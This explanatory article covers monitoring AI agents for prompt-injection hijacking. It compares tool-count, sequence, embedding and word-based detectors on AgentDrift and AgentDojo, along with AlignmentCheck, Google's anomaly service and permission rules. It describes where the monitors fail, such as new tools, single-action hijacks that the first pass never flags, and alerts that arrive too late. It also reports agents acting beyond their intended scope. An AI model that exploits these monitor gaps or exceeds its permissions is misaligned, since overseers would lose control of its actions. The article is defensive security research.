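A detector with one input per known tool has no input for a new one, so a run that uses only new tools has tool counts of zero. Suppose runs in training call a "read mail" tool twice on average, and the detector subtracts 0.5 from a run's log-odds of being an attack for each call. If a run makes no such calls, its log-odds are 1 higher than an average run's, which multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.7. This increase comes from the absence of a familiar tool and would be the same whatever the new tool did.

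Abbasi and colleagues measured this effect by training the detectors on four of the five domains and testing them on the fifth, whose tools were all new. The zeros added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the tool-count detector's log-odds, multiplying the odds by 5 to 7. Tools contributed that much in only 11% to 15% of training runs.

The sequence detector has a spare code for unknown tools, but no run in its training data contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned to interpret that code. In the new domains, the tool names raised the log-odds of harmless runs by an average of 6.5 compared with training, multiplying the odds by almost 700.

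To remedy this, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the code for unknown tools 20% of the time during training, so the network learned to evaluate runs with missing names. They then tested the detectors on familiar kinds of task while hiding a growing share of the names.

| Detector | Area under the curve, all tools known | No tools known | False alarms, all tools known | No tools known |
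|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

Without the remedy, the sequence detector is the best of the first three when all tools are known and the worst when none are. The order reverses at some point as the share of calls to known tools falls from 78% to 48%, so a company that replaced half of its agents' tools could lose the advantage of the more elaborate detector. AgentDrift may exaggerate the problem because its domains share no tools. In a similar test on a second benchmark, adding tool counts did not consistently worsen the ranking.

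A text embedding instead places a new tool near others with similar names, arguments and results, so "issue refund" might land close to "send payment" and the detector can apply what it learned about payments. The embedding detector still ranked runs well in the five unfamiliar domains, with areas under the curve between 0.90 and 0.96. But similar wording can mislead, since an embedding might put "archive account" next to "delete account" even though only archiving is easy to reverse.

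The embedding detector's threshold also failed. Its false alarms rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the new domains, and in banking it caught only 35% of hijacked runs. Resetting a threshold without labels helps only partly. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain to restore the original alert rate, and the tool-count detector's false alarms fell to between 22% and 31%. When they adapted the method to a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

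Features that ignore tool names avoid the problem because they do not register that a tool is new. The behaviour detector checks names for a few words such as "send" or "delete", but otherwise treats an unseen tool the same as a familiar one. Its ranking did not get measurably worse in any new domain. However, it relied heavily on the length of the tool results, which apparently differed because of how AgentDrift's runs were generated. Removing the two length measurements lowered its area under the curve by 0.11 to 0.22.

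None of these encodings treats a tool's newness as evidence by itself, the way PHAD treated new header values. A separate check for tools with a count of zero can do that, and Exabeam's *Seeing the invisible* lists first-time tool use among the anomalies that the security company's product can flag. A first use is more surprising from an agent that has used few different tools over the same number of calls. If an agent has used 20 tools in 10,000 calls, the Witten-Bell estimate gives a 0.2% chance that its next call will go to a new tool, so a new tool scores 9 bits. If it has used 400 tools in 10,000 calls, the chance is 3.8% and a new tool scores 4.7 bits.

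### Moving to another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs by five commercial models, most of them from 2024. Of the runs they used, 2,294 contained a successful attack and 392 contained no attack. Only 7.5% of the tool calls were to tools that also appear in AgentDrift.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
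| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The figures are areas under the curve on AgentDojo, where 0.5 is chance. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. New tools cannot fully explain this, because the embedding detector had worked with new tools in AgentDrift's unfamiliar domains. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, their attacks and how they define a successful attack, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

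The word detector's near-perfect scores came from incidental patterns in the data, much as time-to-live values had helped PHAD in the 1999 test. In AgentDrift, "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones, and many other words differ in the same way. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of the runs where the attack succeeded, 94.7% of those where it failed and none of the benign runs. A detector can therefore use these phrases to identify attacked runs, but they give little indication of whether the agent obeyed.

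AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an area under the curve of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It compares an action with the current request, so it doesn't depend on a history recorded elsewhere. These results may somewhat overstate its performance because Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo. With Claude, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones. At a 2% attack rate, about 32% of those alerts would be correct, though with only 392 benign runs the plausible range is 20% to 59%. With Llama, about 10% of alerts would be correct.

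All the detectors in the study scored completed runs, so the detection rates measure the share of attacks an analyst could find afterwards, not the share prevented. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the detectors.

### An agent that pages through a catalogue

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a commercial service, runs a lightweight statistical pass and then a language model, the same order as AESOP's two stages. It was in private preview in September 2026, when Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* described how it works.

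In the example, an agent has a tool that lists a company's stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly from different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Every call may be allowed and free of errors. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. A language model then reads the exchange and identifies it as systematic scraping. The service reports a critical finding with a 95% probability and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool. It can also examine individual calls and their parameters if a case needs a closer look.

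A monitor that compares each action with the user's request might miss this case, because the user asked for the items. An employee checking the company's stock could make the same request for a good reason, so the language model can distinguish the two cases only if the record shows who asked and why.

As with AESOP, the language model reviews only what the first pass flags, so the system misses a hijacked agent that sends one email to the wrong person but makes an ordinary number of calls.

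Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists the threats that the service covers, including tool misuse and endless loops, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The 95% in the example is a confidence score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, and not a measured rate. To test that figure, someone would have to investigate many findings with a score of 95% and see whether about 95 in 100 were real.

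The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. A customer's application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls. If the agent needs 100 calls to copy the catalogue and the finding arrives after 40, blocking the rest protects 60% of the items. But a finding about a single bank transfer arrives after the money has been sent.

### What is normal for an agent?

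Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour monitoring, published a survey on this question in November 2026. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI reported that 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty defining it.

About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Roughly half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people. These are opinions about the respondents' own organisations, and Abnormal AI has an interest in the result. Less than two months earlier,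 it had announced a product that monitors agents' behaviour (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite*, 2026).

The difficulty is understandable, whatever the exact share. An agent's steps depend on its task, and it may choose steps or systems that the person who assigned the task never mentioned. Some runs are also very short. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such a run without knowing which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job also has no history of its own.

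Rules of thumb about human behavior don't apply to agents either. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at Exabeam, points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds. A monitor built for office workers could flag both behaviors as suspicious.

A separate baseline for each kind of task would help. Suppose an agent exports a customer list in 1 of every 1,000 runs, which scores about 10 bits. The export may be routine in monthly reports but unheard of in refund requests, yet a single baseline scores it the same in both.

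But separate baselines leave less history for each task. If 10,000 past runs are spread evenly over 200 kinds of task, each kind has only 50. A legitimate step that occurs in 2% of runs of one kind then has a 36% chance of being absent from that kind's history, and the agent would trigger a false alarm when it first took that step.

### Fixed permissions and history-based flags

A company can do without a baseline by listing the tools and data that each agent may use and refusing everything else. These permissions work from the agent's first day and stop forbidden actions before they happen. The agent also cannot use a new tool until someone approves it.

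In practice, many agents have more access than they need. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), another vendor's survey, from Cequence Security, found that 94% of security and IT leaders were confident that their agents had only the access they needed. But only 33% gave agents the minimum access, and only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempted an action. 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

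Even tight permissions can't prevent misuse of a tool the agent needs. A payment agent must be able to make payments, and whether a transfer is dangerous may depend on where the agent got the payee's details. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested rules that depend on earlier steps in the same run. Their five general rules require approval before risky actions such as deleting, paying or sending data.

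On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, 70% of successful attacks broke at least one rule, but so did 29% of benign runs. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than 5% of such alerts would be correct, so these fixed rules were no more precise than most of the learned detectors. This is mainly because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. In banking tasks, where payments are normal, they flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of benign runs.

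More specific rules, such as one that checks where a payee came from, were better at separating attacks from ordinary work, but they depend on a record that hostile text cannot alter. Kekatos and colleagues found that tying each payee to the lookup that returned it stopped the tampering they tested, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

History-based flags can catch unusual use of permitted tools, such as the copying of the catalogue, without a specific rule against it. They can't identify a harmful action that looks like ordinary work, or a bad habit that is already part of the agent's history. If an agent has opened confidential salary files every day since it was installed, the monitor will treat this as normal. A permission check would have refused access on the first day, provided those files weren't on the permitted list.

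Permissions are better for blocking actions that are never acceptable, because the company has no reason to wait for a pattern. History-based flags are more useful for actions that are acceptable in some amounts or combinations, and false alarms do less damage if a flag triggers a review or slows the agent's calls instead of stopping the agent. The history can also improve the permissions by showing which tools an agent hasn't used for months. Someone who knows the agent's job should check before removing those tools, since an agent that helps close the annual accounts may need some of them only once a year.
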